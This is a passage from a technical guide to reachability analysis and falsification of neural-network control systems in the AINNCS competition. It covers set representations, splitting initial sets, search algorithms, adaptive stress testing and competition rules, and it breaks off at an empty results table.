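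For a goal like this, a reachability tool usually proves that the whole enclosure is inside the region at a single time, but the specification only requires each run to reach the region at some time. If different runs pass through the region at different times, the tool may return "unknown" even though no counterexample exists.

### Pilots and input signals

In VerticalCAS, the pilot decides how strongly to follow the network's advice. With g for the acceleration of gravity (32.2 ft/s²), the permitted vertical accelerations are:

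| Advisory | The pilot may choose |
|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | −g/8, 0 or g/8 |
| Do not climb, or descend | −g/3, −7g/24 or −g/4 |
| Do not descend, or climb | g/4, 7g/24 or g/3 |
| Strengthen descent | −g/3 |
| Strengthen climb | g/3 |

The acceleration is zero if the advisory has not changed and the aircraft already complies with it, except under "clear of conflict". Over ten seconds of "clear of conflict", a pilot who always picks g/8 ends up about 400 feet higher than one who always picks −g/8, which is about four times the required vertical separation of 100 feet.

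The reachability tools replace the pilot with fixed rules. A violation under either rule is also a violation of the full problem, because the pilot may make the same choices, but a proof doesn't carry over. This is true even if the rule always brings the aircraft closer together, because such a rule accounts only for the next step, and an acceleration that looks harmless now may lead the network to give worse advice later.

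A falsifier doesn't need the simplification, because it can search over the pilot's response in each of the ten steps along with the initial altitude and climb rate. It could then find a violation in a case that a reachability tool has verified for a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration, and both results would be correct. Siefert and colleagues use a reachability method whose sets can consist of many separate pieces, and they present VerticalCAS as an example it can handle without the simplifying assumptions that other reachability methods need.

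Input signals also affect whether both tools get the same problem, because a falsifier searches only the signals its configuration can produce. The falsification category has two settings. In the first, participants choose the form of the signal within certain limits, and in the second, the organisers fix it. For the levitating magnet, the first setting allows the target position to jump as often as every 3 time units, while the second requires exactly three constant segments over 40 time units. A counterexample from the second setting is also valid in the first, but many signals from the first are not allowed in the second.

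The same control-point values can also produce different signals, depending on how a tool interpolates between them. The falsifier Ψ-TaLiRo draws a smooth curve through its control points in the first setting and holds each value constant in the second. FalCAuN restricts the steam condenser's input to three values (3.99, 4.00 and 4.01) at its control points and connects the points with straight lines. If a reachability tool had proved a requirement only for piecewise constant signals, a violation found with a smooth curve would not contradict the proof.

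Rounding alone can push a valid input outside its allowed range. One fuel control requirement allows throttle angles strictly below 61.2 degrees. The falsifier ARIsTEO produced angles just under the limit, but the file format for submitting results rounded them to 61.2, and the organisers' software rejected them as invalid. Khandait and colleagues conclude that ARIsTEO and the organisers' software were both correct, and that the file's limited precision caused the disagreement. The same could happen to a counterexample that starts at the edge of an initial box, so storing starting states at full precision is safer.

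### Unclear benchmark descriptions

Attitude control, in which a network steers the rotation of a rigid body, is the most confusing case in the 2026 competition. The state consists of three angular velocities (ω₁ to ω₃) and three orientation parameters (ψ₁ to ψ₃), and the system should not enter an unsafe box within 3 s. Sasaki and colleagues then add, "We want to show that the above specification does not hold." Read literally, this sentence implies that the expected verdict is "falsified", but CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verify the benchmark. The sentence would make sense if "specification" meant the description of the unsafe box, since the aim would then be to show that the system never enters it, but the intended meaning is unclear.

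immrax's result adds to the confusion. Its results table marks attitude control as falsified, while the accompanying text reports that the tool was able to verify it. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues list attitude control with the pendulum as the two benchmarks on which immrax's different treatment of the feedback led to different results, and the 2026 report repeats the point. That favours the table. On the other hand, for the pendulum the immrax developers show a simulated run that breaks the requirement, and for attitude control they show only a reachable set. An enclosure that overlaps the unsafe box would justify "unknown", not "falsified". A simulated run with continuous feedback that enters the box would settle the matter, so this is a useful job for a falsifier.

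Its robustness function has to define the margin at each instant as the largest of the six variables' distances from their unsafe intervals, because a state is unsafe only if all six variables are in those intervals at once. At time zero, ω₃ is at least 0.65 and its unsafe interval ends at 0.2, so the margin is at least 0.45. Using the smallest distance instead would give a starting margin of about 0.04 and report a violation as soon as any single variable entered its interval.

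In VerticalCAS, the variable τ is the time until the aircraft are no longer horizontally separated. Sasaki and colleagues write that τ falls by one each second, but their update equation adds one. Siefert and colleagues subtract one, which matches the written description. The sign matters because the networks take τ as an input.

The climb and descent advisories are also in feet per second, but their values of 1,500 and 2,500 would then be faster than sound. The unit is presumably feet per minute, and 1,500 feet per minute is 25 feet per second. An aircraft that starts at −25.5 or −28.5 feet per second would then already comply with an advisory to descend at 1,500 feet per minute. With the unit as printed, no aircraft could comply within ten seconds, so the rule that sets the acceleration to zero would never apply to these advisories.

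The quadrotor's altitude has to reach a band from 0.94 to 1.06 and stay there, with a horizon of 5 s, but the description doesn't give a deadline for reaching the band. If any time up to 5 s is acceptable, a run passes as long as it is in the band at the final instant. A falsifier that requires arrival by 4 s is checking a stricter specification.

### What has to match

Before comparing a verdict from a reachability tool with one from a falsifier, check that both used the same:

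- **Plant:** the equations, constants and units, and either continuous time or the same discrete steps.
- **Network:** the file, the order of its inputs and any scaling of its outputs.
- **Feedback:** the control period, and whether the output stays constant in between.
- **Initial set:** the exact box, from the same year's benchmark.
- **Free choices:** the permitted pilot responses, disturbances and input signals.
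- **Specification:** the formula, its time window and the treatment of time between samples.

If a falsifier still reports a violation where a reachability tool reports a proof, a validated simulation of the counterexample in the reachability tool's version of the problem can narrow down the cause. If the violation persists there, one of the tools has a bug. If it disappears, the two versions differ somewhere, or the original violation was a numerical error.

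## Running a reachability tool on a neural controller

Reachability tools work through the horizon one control period at a time. The procedure has hardly changed since *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) set it out as a short loop. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses almost the same loop to describe the tools it compares. The tools differ mainly in the shapes they use to represent the sets and in how much of the relationship between state and control those shapes preserve.

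### One control period

Write X_i for the set that encloses all possible states at the start of control period i. For the first period, this is the initial set. The tool then repeats four steps:

1. Compute a set U_i that contains the network's output N(x) for every state x in X_i.
2. Hold the output, which means treating the control as a constant that may have any value in U_i until the period ends.
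3. Push the set through the plant, by enclosing every solution of x' = f(x, u) that starts in X_i with a control from U_i.
4. Take the enclosure at the end of the period as X_(i+1) and start again.

In step 3, tools usually divide the control period into shorter time steps. For each time step, the tool computes a set that covers all the states the loop passes through, so it can also check the specification between control outputs.

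Most of the error in step 1 comes from the network's activation functions. Many set shapes can pass exactly through the linear layers, but not through the activation functions between them. A ReLU neuron outputs max(0, z), where z is its input. If z is positive for every state in the set, the neuron outputs z, and if z is always negative, it outputs 0. The tool can handle both cases exactly. If z ranges from −1 to 1, the graph has a corner at 0, and the tool has to cover it with something simpler, such as the band between the lines z/2 and z/2 + 1/2. This band is 0.5 high, and the following layers carry that uncertainty forward. For inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, the corresponding band is only 0.05 high, so smaller sets give tighter results. Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid are curved, so every neuron adds a little error.

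### How intervals lose the link between state and control

Suppose that the next state is x + u and that the network computes exactly u = −x/2. The controller then halves the state in every period, and states between 1 and 2 move to between 0.5 and 1. A tool that keeps only the range of the network's output would calculate:

u ∈ [−1, −0.5]
x + u ∈ [1, 2] + [−1, −0.5] = [0, 1.5]

The computed interval is 1.5 wide, while the true set has shrunk to 0.5. Reaching the interval's lower end of 0 would require the state 1 and the control −1 together, but the network outputs −1 only at the state 2. The error also compounds, so after ten periods the interval would be about 58 wide and the true set about 0.001.

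As Jafarpour and colleagues put it, using the full output range treats the controller as an adversary, so the analysis misses the stabilising effect the controller was built to provide. Describing the control as a function of the state fixes this. If a tool can show that u = −x/2 + e, with an error e of at most 0.05 in either direction, then x + u = x/2 + e, which lies between 0.45 and 1.05. This range is slightly too wide, but the set now shrinks as it should.

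Boxes lose information even without a controller. If a square with sides of length 1 is rotated by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has sides of length 1.41. Eight such rotations return the square to its original position, but a tool that draws a new box after each rotation ends up with a box whose sides have length 16. This is called the wrapping effect, and it matters for plants that oscillate. Wang and colleagues reduce it inside the network by keeping the original box, multiplying the linear maps together, and computing a new box only at the end.

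### The sets that each tool uses

The four tools in the 2026 competition keep the link between state and control in different ways.

| Tool | Network | Plant |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | polynomial zonotopes | polynomial zonotopes |
| CROWN-Reach | linear upper and lower bounds | Taylor models |
| JuliaReach | zonotopes | Taylor models |
| immrax | linear bounds | intervals or polytopes |

A zonotope is a centre c plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

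c + β₁g₁ + … + β_m g_m, with every β between −1 and 1

If the state and the control share the same weights, errors can cancel. In the example above, the states from 1 to 2 are x = 1.5 + 0.5β, and the control is u = −0.75 − 0.25β. Their sum is 0.75 + 0.25β, which gives the exact range, 0.5 to 1. Zonotopes preserve linear relationships like this one, but they need an extra error term for curved ones.

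CORA's polynomial zonotopes also allow powers and products of the weights, such as β₁² or β₁β₂, so they can represent curved sets. For example, the points (β, β²) form an arc of a parabola. An ordinary zonotope has to replace β² with an independent number between 0 and 1, so it covers a whole rectangle. CORA passes these sets through the network layer by layer. According to Sasaki and colleagues, it can automatically refine its approximation of the neurons when a tighter result is needed.

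A Taylor model consists of a polynomial and an error interval that together enclose a function. The pendulum's gravity term contains sin θ, and for starting angles between 1.0 and 1.175 a simple Taylor model of it is

sin θ ∈ 0.8855 + 0.4647 (θ − 1.0875) + [−0.0036, 0]

An interval alone would bound sin θ between about 0.841 and 0.923, a width of 0.08. The Taylor model's error interval is less than a twentieth as wide, because the polynomial captures most of the variation as a function of θ. For a whole plant, the polynomial can express the state at time t in terms of the starting state, so the tool can determine roughly which starting states lead to which end of the enclosure.

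For each network output, CROWN-Reach computes linear lower and upper bounds as functions of the state, then substitutes them into the Taylor models of the plant. Wang and colleagues tested an earlier combination of the same kinds of component, the network verifier α,β-CROWN and the plant analyser Flow*, but passed only output ranges between them. That version returned "unknown" on most benchmarks, including a cruise control problem on which it ran for half an hour. CROWN-Reach verifies the competition's cruise control benchmark in under three seconds. The networks, initial sets and computers were different, so the two results don't isolate the effect of passing linear bounds instead of ranges, but that change probably explains much of the improvement.

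JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the plant but encloses the network's output with zonotopes, so it has to convert between the two in every control period. Published classifications differ on how much of the link survives. Wang and colleagues put JuliaReach among the tools that enclose only the range of the states, while Jafarpour and colleagues list it with those that approximate the system and network as functions. Wang and colleagues also put CORA in the range group, because the weights in a polynomial zonotope are not the same variables as the starting state. Both tools can still preserve some dependence within their sets, as the zonotope example shows.

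immrax turns the reachability problem into an ordinary simulation. In its interval method, each state variable has a lower and an upper bound, and the tool derives differential equations for the bounds themselves. Cruise control has six state variables, so this "embedding system" has twelve. A single run of it gives a box around all runs of the original system, at a cost not far from that of an ordinary simulation. The drawback is that the simpler version of the method works out the worst case for each variable separately. Jafarpour and colleagues also describe a version that uses the plant's derivatives to capture how the plant and network interact to first order.

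For harder problems, immrax uses polytopes, which are sets defined by linear inequalities. A polytope can have slanted faces, so unlike an axis-aligned box, it can represent that initial states with larger angles also have larger velocities. The tool follows one central run and adjusts the faces over time using the system linearised around that run.

### Cruise control as a worked run

All four tools verify the adaptive cruise control benchmark, with no reported need to split the initial set. Initially, the ego car's velocity is between 30 and 30.2, the distance between the cars is between 79 and 100, and their relative velocity is between 1.8 and 2.2. Each tool encloses the network's output over these input ranges, with the other two inputs, set speed and time gap, held fixed.

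The tool then holds the resulting range of acceleration commands for 0.1 s and propagates the set of states through the six plant equations. The car responds to a command with a lag, so an imprecise enclosure of the network's output widens the state set only slightly at first. If the enclosure is 1 wide, the range of the ego car's velocity grows by less than 0.01 in the first period. The lead car's motion doesn't depend on the network. After 50 periods, the tool has covered the full 5 s.

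To check the specification, immrax compares the range of the actual distance with the range of the safe distance. The proof succeeds if the ranges never overlap. This comparison loses some information because both distances depend on the ego car, but the margin is large. By a rough calculation from the plant equations, an ego car starting from the worst state would need an acceleration command of about 0.9 for the entire 5 s to use up the margin. A tool can therefore prove the specification with quite a loose enclosure of the network, as long as it rules out sustained acceleration of that size.

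That helps explain why immrax succeeds here with its simpler interval method, while it uses polytopes for its other benchmarks. Sasaki and colleagues report these times, all from the same server, although immrax's is for a different closed loop:

| Tool | Feedback | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | sample-and-hold | 3.18 s |
| CROWN-Reach | sample-and-hold | 2.92 s |
| JuliaReach | sample-and-hold | 0.49 s |
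| immrax | continuous | 0.12 s |

Someone who installs JuliaReach and runs this benchmark once may wait much longer than half a second. Wang and colleagues found that by default it treated the first run as a warm-up and reported the time of a second, identical run. When they timed first runs, six small benchmarks each took about 17 to 20 s, and memory allocation took the largest share of that time. Sasaki and colleagues don't say whether the 2026 times leave out a warm-up. The same question applies to immrax, which also compiles its code when it runs.

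### Splitting the initial set

The single pendulum has a much smaller margin, and JuliaReach proves its specification only after splitting the initial set. It divides the range of angles into three parts and the range of velocities into four, which gives 12 boxes of unequal size. It then runs the full analysis on each box for 20 control periods, so it encloses the network's output 240 times. This takes about 4 s in total.

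Splitting works because many errors shrink faster than the box. In the Taylor model of sin θ above, the error interval depends on the square of the range of angles, so cutting the range to a third reduces the interval from 0.0036 to about 0.0004. In a ReLU network, a smaller box also leaves fewer neurons whose input can be either positive or negative.

Plain interval arithmetic improves more slowly. Jafarpour and colleagues give an example in which two ways of writing the same function produce different bounds. If x and y both range from −1 to 1, then (x + y)² gives the interval from 0 to 4, while x² + 2xy + y² gives −2 to 4, because interval arithmetic treats the three terms as unrelated. They also divide the box into 1,024 equal parts. If that means 32 along each side, the worst lower bound for the second form improves from −2 to about −0.24, still below the true minimum of 0. Writing the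 function as (x + y)² removes the error without extra computation, so rewriting the formula is worth trying before splitting the box.

Proving a property for the whole initial set requires proving it for every small box. A counterexample in any box disproves the property for the whole set. If no box has a counterexample but at least one remains "unknown", the overall verdict is "unknown". The boxes don't depend on each other, so a computer can analyse them in parallel.

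Tools that compute tighter enclosures need fewer boxes. For TORA's ReLU controller, JuliaReach needs 240 boxes because the approximation error is, in its developers' words, "hard to tame", whereas CROWN-Reach divides only the cart's position and velocity and needs 12. The number of boxes also depends on the controller. In the navigation benchmark, CROWN-Reach uses 640 boxes for the network from standard reinforcement learning and 25 for the network trained on whole sets of states. CORA needs recursive splitting for the standard network, repeatedly dividing boxes into smaller ones as required.

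It can be better to split a narrow dimension than a wider one. On the unicycle, JuliaReach divides the heading into seven parts, although its range is only 0.01 radians, and leaves one of the position coordinates, with a range of 0.05, undivided. The finer division probably helps because a small error in heading becomes a larger error in position as the vehicle moves.

### Choosing the other settings

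JuliaReach has three main settings for the plant. The tolerance controls how accurately the tool follows the motion, and in Taylor methods of this kind a smaller tolerance generally leads to shorter time steps. The order in time is the highest power of t in the expansion, and the order in space is the highest power of the deviation from the centre of the set. The competition settings vary widely:

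| Benchmark | Tolerance | Order in time | Order in space | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 0.000000001 | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| Attitude control | 0.0001 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Cruise control | 0.001 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Navigation, trained on sets | 0.001 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| TORA, two other controllers | 0.02 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 0.03 | 3 | 1 | 240 |
| Unicycle | 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 21 |

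The pendulum's tolerance is a hundred million times smaller than the unicycle's, but the order in space is always 1. The polynomials are therefore linear in the deviation from the centre, and all curvature goes into the error interval. The order is probably kept low to limit computation, since a polynomial in six variables has 7 coefficients at order 1, 84 at order 3 and 462 at order 5. With linear polynomials, the boxes must be small to keep the curvature error down.

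The control period is not one of these settings, even though it is also a time step, because changing it changes the closed loop.

CORA's developers say they adjusted its parameters for each benchmark to balance precision against computing time, and the other teams also report benchmark-specific settings. The published times therefore exclude the time spent finding those settings. A newcomer will probably have several failed attempts on an unfamiliar problem.

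Trying many settings doesn't weaken the eventual proof. Each setting should give a valid over-approximation, so an engineer can discard twenty inconclusive runs and keep the one that succeeds. But a proof for a smaller initial set covers fewer starting states. CORA's results table marks CartPole as verified but adds an asterisk, because the proof covers only a box with each side reduced to 40% of its original length. In four dimensions, that is about 2.6% of the original volume.

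A sensible way to tune is to start with a loose tolerance and no splitting, then plot the enclosures with some simulated runs. If the enclosures are too wide, the first thing to try is a smaller tolerance. If that makes little difference, the error probably comes from the network or the size of the set, and splitting is more likely to help.

### Simulating before proving

No setting can produce a valid proof if the controller is unsafe, so it makes sense to look for a violation first. CORA does this on most benchmarks by simulating random runs. If a run violates the specification, CORA repeats the reachability analysis from that run's starting state alone. This validated simulation uses the same loop as a proof, but X_0 is a single point, so the network's output is nearly a single number and the enclosure stays narrow. The enclosure can still be too wide to confirm a violation. For example,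 if a simulation puts the pendulum at an angle of 1.0002 after 0.5 s, just over the limit of 1, but the validated enclosure runs from 0.9998 to 1.0006, the violation remains unconfirmed.

JuliaReach encloses the run from a starting point that its user chooses, without a random search, and stops as soon as it detects a violation. This takes little computing time, but the user has to guess a starting point that leads to a violation. For the double pendulum and the airplane, a corner of the set of possible starting points worked.

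Sasaki and colleagues don't describe a validation step for the counterexamples that CROWN-Reach finds by sampling, so there is a small chance that a run barely crossing a limit does so only because of numerical error. Repeating such a run in CORA or JuliaReach would remove the doubt.

The search takes little time compared with a proof. On VerticalCAS, CORA took 0.03 to 0.07 s in the five cases where it found a violation, and 0.12 to 0.22 s in the three where it went on to a proof.

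Simulated runs can also be used to check the reachability tool itself. Every run from the initial set has to stay inside the enclosures, so a single run outside them shows that something is wrong. In 2023, Wang and colleagues found that CORA's sets for a quadrotor failed to cover the simulated runs. In another benchmark, both CORA's sets and its simulations differed from those of the other tools, which could mean that CORA was analysing a different system. Wang and colleagues developed a competing tool, and their findings concern an older version of CORA. The check is still worth doing with any tool, because a plot of a few dozen runs can reveal a mistake that wouldn't be visible from a "verified" result alone.

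### DeepNNC's bounds from sampled runs

*Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023) presents DeepNNC, a tool that simulates runs from individual starting states and bounds the results for the states between them. The bounds come from a Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly the result can change with the starting state. DeepNNC treats the closed loop as a black box, so it works with any network and plant for which such a constant exists.

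Take two starting states of the pendulum that differ only in their angle, 1.10 and 1.15, and suppose that their margins at 0.5 s are 0.04 and 0.03. If the margin changes by at most K for each radian of starting angle, the lowest it can be anywhere between the two is

(0.04 + 0.03)/2 − K × 0.05/2

With K = 1, this is 0.01, so every start between them is safe at that moment. With K = 2, it is −0.015, so the starts between them may or may not all be safe, and DeepNNC would simulate another run from the point where the bound is lowest. It repeats this until the bound is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest value observed so far.

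The weak point is the constant K, which Zhang and colleagues estimate by taking the steepest change between neighbouring samples and multiplying it by a factor greater than 1. If the result changes sharply between two samples, the estimate can be too low, which makes the bound wrong. They present a proof that DeepNNC's verdicts are sound even when the search stops early, but the proof holds only if K is valid, and a finite number of samples can't guarantee that.

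They also derive a guaranteed constant from the Lipschitz constants of the plant and network, but it grows very quickly. For the pendulum, assuming that the network's constant is 1, it would reach about 6,000 after 20 control periods. Starting states would then have to be about 0.00001 radians apart to prove a margin of 0.035. Like the interval example, the formula ignores the controller's stabilising effect, so its bound is valid but too loose to use. A "safe" result from DeepNNC is therefore stronger evidence than the same simulations alone, but weaker than a proof from a tool that encloses every run.

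## Running a falsifier on a neural controller

A falsifier does not have to compute enclosing sets. The difficulty is choosing which runs to simulate, because even a large number of runs covers only a tiny part of the possible starting states or input signals.

### The search loop

For the single pendulum, the search runs over two numbers, p and q, each between 0 and 1. They give the starting state:

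θ(0) = 1 + 0.175p
ω(0) = 0.2q

The falsifier then repeats these steps:

1. Choose p and q.
2. Simulate 20 control periods, with the torque constant for 0.05 s at a time.
3. Compute the robustness of the run.
4. If it is negative, stop and return the starting state as a counterexample. If the budget is used up, stop without a result. Otherwise, store the value and choose again.

An input signal has a value at every instant, so the falsifier first has to reduce it to a few numbers. It usually chooses values at fixed times, called control points, and interpolates between them. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives an example with the competition's automatic transmission, which has a conventional controller. The car's speed must stay at or below 120 for the first 20 s of a 50 s run. Seven control points describe the throttle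 and three describe the brake, so the falsifier searches over ten numbers.

With full throttle at all seven points and no braking, the car reaches 120.2 and the robustness is about −0.2. With full throttle at only the first three points, it reaches 119.6 within the window, so the robustness is about 0.4 and the run is not a counterexample. The fourth point is at about 25 s, after the window closes, but interpolation starts lowering the throttle at about 17 s. This would not happen with a piecewise-constant signal.

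### Choosing the next trial

The simplest falsifier picks each trial uniformly at random and checks only the sign of its robustness value. If violations fill a fraction p of the search space, it needs 1/p simulations on average to find one. It is a useful baseline because a guided search that needs more simulations than random search has gained nothing from its guidance.

Simulated annealing makes a random change to the current candidate and always accepts the change if the robustness falls. If the robustness rises by Δ, it accepts the change with probability exp(−Δ/T), where the temperature T decreases during the search. For a rise of 0.02, the probability is 67% at T = 0.05 but only 2% at T = 0.005. The algorithm can therefore leave a region where the robustness is low but still positive early in the search, and later it mostly accepts changes that lower the robustness.

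CMA-ES draws a group of candidates from a normal distribution, keeps those with the lowest robustness, and moves and reshapes the distribution to fit them. If low robustness values lie along a diagonal, for example where both the starting angle and velocity are high, the distribution stretches in that direction.

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the results so far. The model predicts the robustness of an untried candidate and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. Suppose it predicts 0.04 for one candidate with a standard deviation of 0.01, and 0.08 for another with a standard deviation of 0.06. Despite its higher predicted robustness, the second has about a 9% chance of being negative, compared with 0.003% for the first, so a search for the most likely violation would try the second.

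Ψ-TaLiRo offers two searches of this kind. ConBO-LS samples 100 points first and then chooses one point at a time. If a model has several requirements, ConBO-LS searches for a violation of their conjunction and drops each requirement once it has been violated. Part-X divides the search space into regions and uses a local model in each to decide where to sample and what to split further. It also estimates how much of the space violates the requirement. Ψ-TaLiRo also accepts new optimisers. Because it is a Python toolbox, it is probably convenient for an AINNCS plant rewritten in Python.

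ForeSee addresses a problem with robustness itself. One requirement on the automatic transmission says that if the engine speed stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 s, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 s. Its robustness is

max(highest engine speed − 3,000, 35 − highest speed)

For a run with a highest engine speed of 3,500 and a highest speed of 30, this is max(500, 5) = 500. The car is already close to the speed limit, but small changes in its speed leave the value at 500, so the optimiser gets no information about them. Khandait and colleagues call this the scale problem. ForeSee avoids comparing the two margins by minimising the robustness of selected parts of the formula separately. It chooses the parts with Monte Carlo tree search and the inputs with CMA-ES. The magnet's settling requirement compares only distances, so the scale problem should matter less there.

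### Learning a model of the system

Several falsifiers use some of their simulations to train a surrogate, a model that imitates the system but runs much faster. They search the surrogate for a candidate violation and then check it by simulating the real system. If the real run meets the requirement, the candidate was spurious, so they add the run to the training data and try again.

ARIsTEO simulates the original model once and fits a simple linear formula to the result. In the competition's configuration, with one input u and one output y, the formula has roughly this form:

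y(k) = a₁y(k−1) + a₂y(k−2) + b₁u(k−2) + b₂u(k−3)

It then runs S-TaLiRo on this formula. The competition version of FlexiFal learns a decision tree that predicts robustness directly from the starting state and input signal. A branch that predicts negative robustness gives ranges for the inputs, and FlexiFal simulates candidates from those ranges.

FReaK fits a linear model to a nonlinear system by adding variables, an approach called Koopman linearisation. For example, the system x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) and y(k+1) = 0.5y(k) + x(k)² is nonlinear because of the square. With a third variable z = x², the equations become y(k+1) = 0.5y(k) + z(k) and z(k+1) = 0.81z(k), which are linear. The linear model is exact in this example, but Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) point out in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* that a nonlinear system may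 have no finite set of variables that makes it exactly linear. FReaK uses up to 20 extra variables, so its model may be only approximate.

FReaK then computes the reachable set of the linear surrogate with CORA, the same software that competes in AINNCS. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) describes how FReaK next combines this set with the specification in a mixed-integer linear program. The solver returns the least robust run of the surrogate, and FReaK tries its starting state and input on the real system. The reachable sets only guide the search, because they enclose the runs of an approximate model with no bound on its error. They can't prove anything about the real controller, even if every surrogate run is safe.

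A learned model can also guide a search over starting states, which is what most AINNCS problems need. *NeuralExplorer* (Goyal and Duggirala, 2020) trains a network on inverse sensitivity, the change in the starting state that would move the run by a chosen amount at a chosen time. For the pendulum, suppose a run reaches an angle of 0.96 at 0.5 s, and raising the starting angle by 0.01 raises this value by 0.005. To reach 1.01, the starting angle would have to rise by about 0.1. The true relationship is not linear, so NeuralExplorer simulates a run from the new start, measures how far the run misses the target and corrects the start again.

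Goyal and Duggirala trained it on a few dozen runs per system. Two of the systems had neural controllers: a car on a hill and a quadrotor with six state variables. After five corrections, 2% to 13% of the original distance to the target remained for these two systems. The paper also shows cases where S-TaLiRo found a violation faster. The results support using the method to steer runs towards a chosen state, but Goyal and Duggirala don't report how often it finds a violation within a fixed budget.

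### Language models as falsifiers

Two recent falsifiers use a large language model to choose the next input. GLLMPro, which joined the competition in 2026, prompts OpenAI's GPT-5 with the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the robustness of earlier trials. LLM-Falsifier, developed by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, also supplies output values from the moment when the requirement came closest to failing. They report that it needed fewer simulations than the competition's tools on 14 of 21 requirements, and that on six of them it typically succeeded on the first attempt.

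A language model can use the meaning of a signal's name. GLLMPro found an input that broke the speed limit of 120 on its first simulation in all ten trials, while random search failed in all ten. Full throttle is an obvious guess for a signal called "throttle", though the benchmarks have been public for years, so the models may also have seen them in training. The levitating magnet's only input is a target position, a name that suggests less about which values to try. With inputs made of three constant segments, GLLMPro needed 158 simulations on average to violate the magnet's settling requirement, and five of the other searches tested in the same setting needed fewer.

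### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. It treats the simulation as a Markov decision process, in which an agent chooses an action in each state and receives a reward. The agent's actions are disturbances, such as a gust of wind or a sensor error. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, where the search disturbs random elements of the environment until the car collides with something.

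The reward usually includes the logarithm of each disturbance's probability and a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. If the disturbances are normally distributed, a disturbance of k standard deviations lowers the reward by k²/2, apart from a constant. Ten pushes of one standard deviation lower it by 5 in total, while a single push of five standard deviations lowers it by 12.5. If both sequences cause a failure, the ten small pushes receive the higher reward because they are more likely.

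One way to search this process is Monte Carlo tree search, which stores disturbances and the resulting states in a tree. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) gives the rule for choosing between disturbances that the search has already tried:

Q(s,a) + c √(log N(s) / N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the estimated value of disturbance a in state s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(s,a) is the number of times the search chose a in s. Suppose that in 100 visits, the search chose one disturbance 90 times and another 10 times, and their estimated values are 0.60 and 0.50. With c = 0.2, the scores are 0.645 and 0.636, so the search chooses the first again. With c = 1, they are 0.83 and 1.18, so it chooses the second.

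There are infinitely many possible disturbances, so the search limits how many it tries in each state. It adds a new one only while the number already tried in state s is below kN(s)^α, where N(s) is the number of visits to s. With k = 1 and α = 0.5, a state with 100 visits has at most about ten disturbances. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) uses this limit, called progressive widening, to handle large or continuous action sets. After adding a disturbance, the search completes the run with random choices to get a first estimate of the disturbance's value.

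Deep reinforcement learning can replace tree search by training a network to choose the disturbances. Koren and colleagues found that it produced failures that were more probable than those from tree search, with fewer calls to the simulator. CRLFal, the reinforcement learning tool in the 2026 competition, also treats falsification as a sequence of decisions, but its reward measures how much each part of the run contributes to violating the formula and doesn't favor likely inputs.

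Nobody seems to have published a run of adaptive stress testing on an AINNCS network, or on a neural pendulum comparable to the one in AINNCS. The nearest case is in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), which tests a neural network that balances a pole on a cart by controlling the force on the cart. Every run starts with the pole upright and at rest, and the search applies disturbances during the run. The AINNCS CartPole problem has the same four state variables, but its starting state varies and the controller must balance the pole by 8 s.

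*Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) tests a neural controller for an inverted pendulum with a related method that samples failures according to their probability. The network has two layers of 32 neurons, and a run fails if the angle reaches 0.5 radians in either direction, since the motor is too weak to recover from there. The results don't carry over to the AINNCS pendulum problem, because every starting angle there is at least 1 radian and would already count as a failure.

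Adaptive stress testing has little to search over in most AINNCS problems because only the starting state can vary. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) shows how to cover a range of starting states with a single search by drawing one at random at the beginning of each run. But if nothing can disturb the run afterwards, this is just random testing. VerticalCAS would suit the method better because the pilot makes choices during the run. Given probabilities for these choices, the method could search for the most likely sequence that leads to a near collision.

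### The rules of the competition

In the falsification category, the falsification rate is the number of a tool's ten trials that find a violation within 1,500 simulations. In the setting where participants choose the form of the input signals, their configurations must be "reasonable", meaning they must not build in knowledge about the solution. The organisers judge this by common sense.

When the organisers check a submitted input, they confirm that it stays within the permitted range, that the reported verdict is correct and that any reported robustness agrees with it. In 2025, their software did not confirm several violations of the magnet's requirements that ARIsTEO and ATheNA had reported. Khandait and colleagues write that a manual inspection did confirm these violations, but they didn't have time to find out why the software hadn't. The 2026 tables show no validated results for either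 tool on the magnet.

The rules are less uniform than they look:

- ConBO-LS shares its 1,500 simulations among all the requirements of a model.
- CRLFal stopped after 100 simulations, and Part-X could use up to 2,000.
- One tool's successful trials on a synthetic model in 2025 took 7,000 simulations on average, far above the official limit.
- ATheNA combines robustness with a hand-written score, which its developers obtained by reverse-engineering each model. For the magnet's settling requirement, the score favours a low target at 20 s and counts for 80% of the total.

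The reported averages leave out failed trials, which can make an unreliable tool look fast. In 2025, ARIsTEO found a violation of the magnet's requirement in four of ten trials with free signals, after 49.8 simulations on average. If the other six trials used the full budget, it ran about 2,300 simulations per violation. ATheNA had a higher average, 321.9, but found a violation in all ten trials. An empty cell in the tables usually means that nobody submitted a result, not that the tool failed.

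### Results on the levitating magnet

The table shows the 2025 results for two versions of the magnet's settling requirement. In the second, the tolerance is 0.005 + 0.04 × |target|, so the magnet may stay further from its target and violations are rarer. Each cell gives the number of successful trials out of ten, followed by the average number of simulations in those trials. "Free" means participants chose the form of the signal.

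| Search | Free | Three segments | Wider tolerance, free | Wider tolerance, three segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
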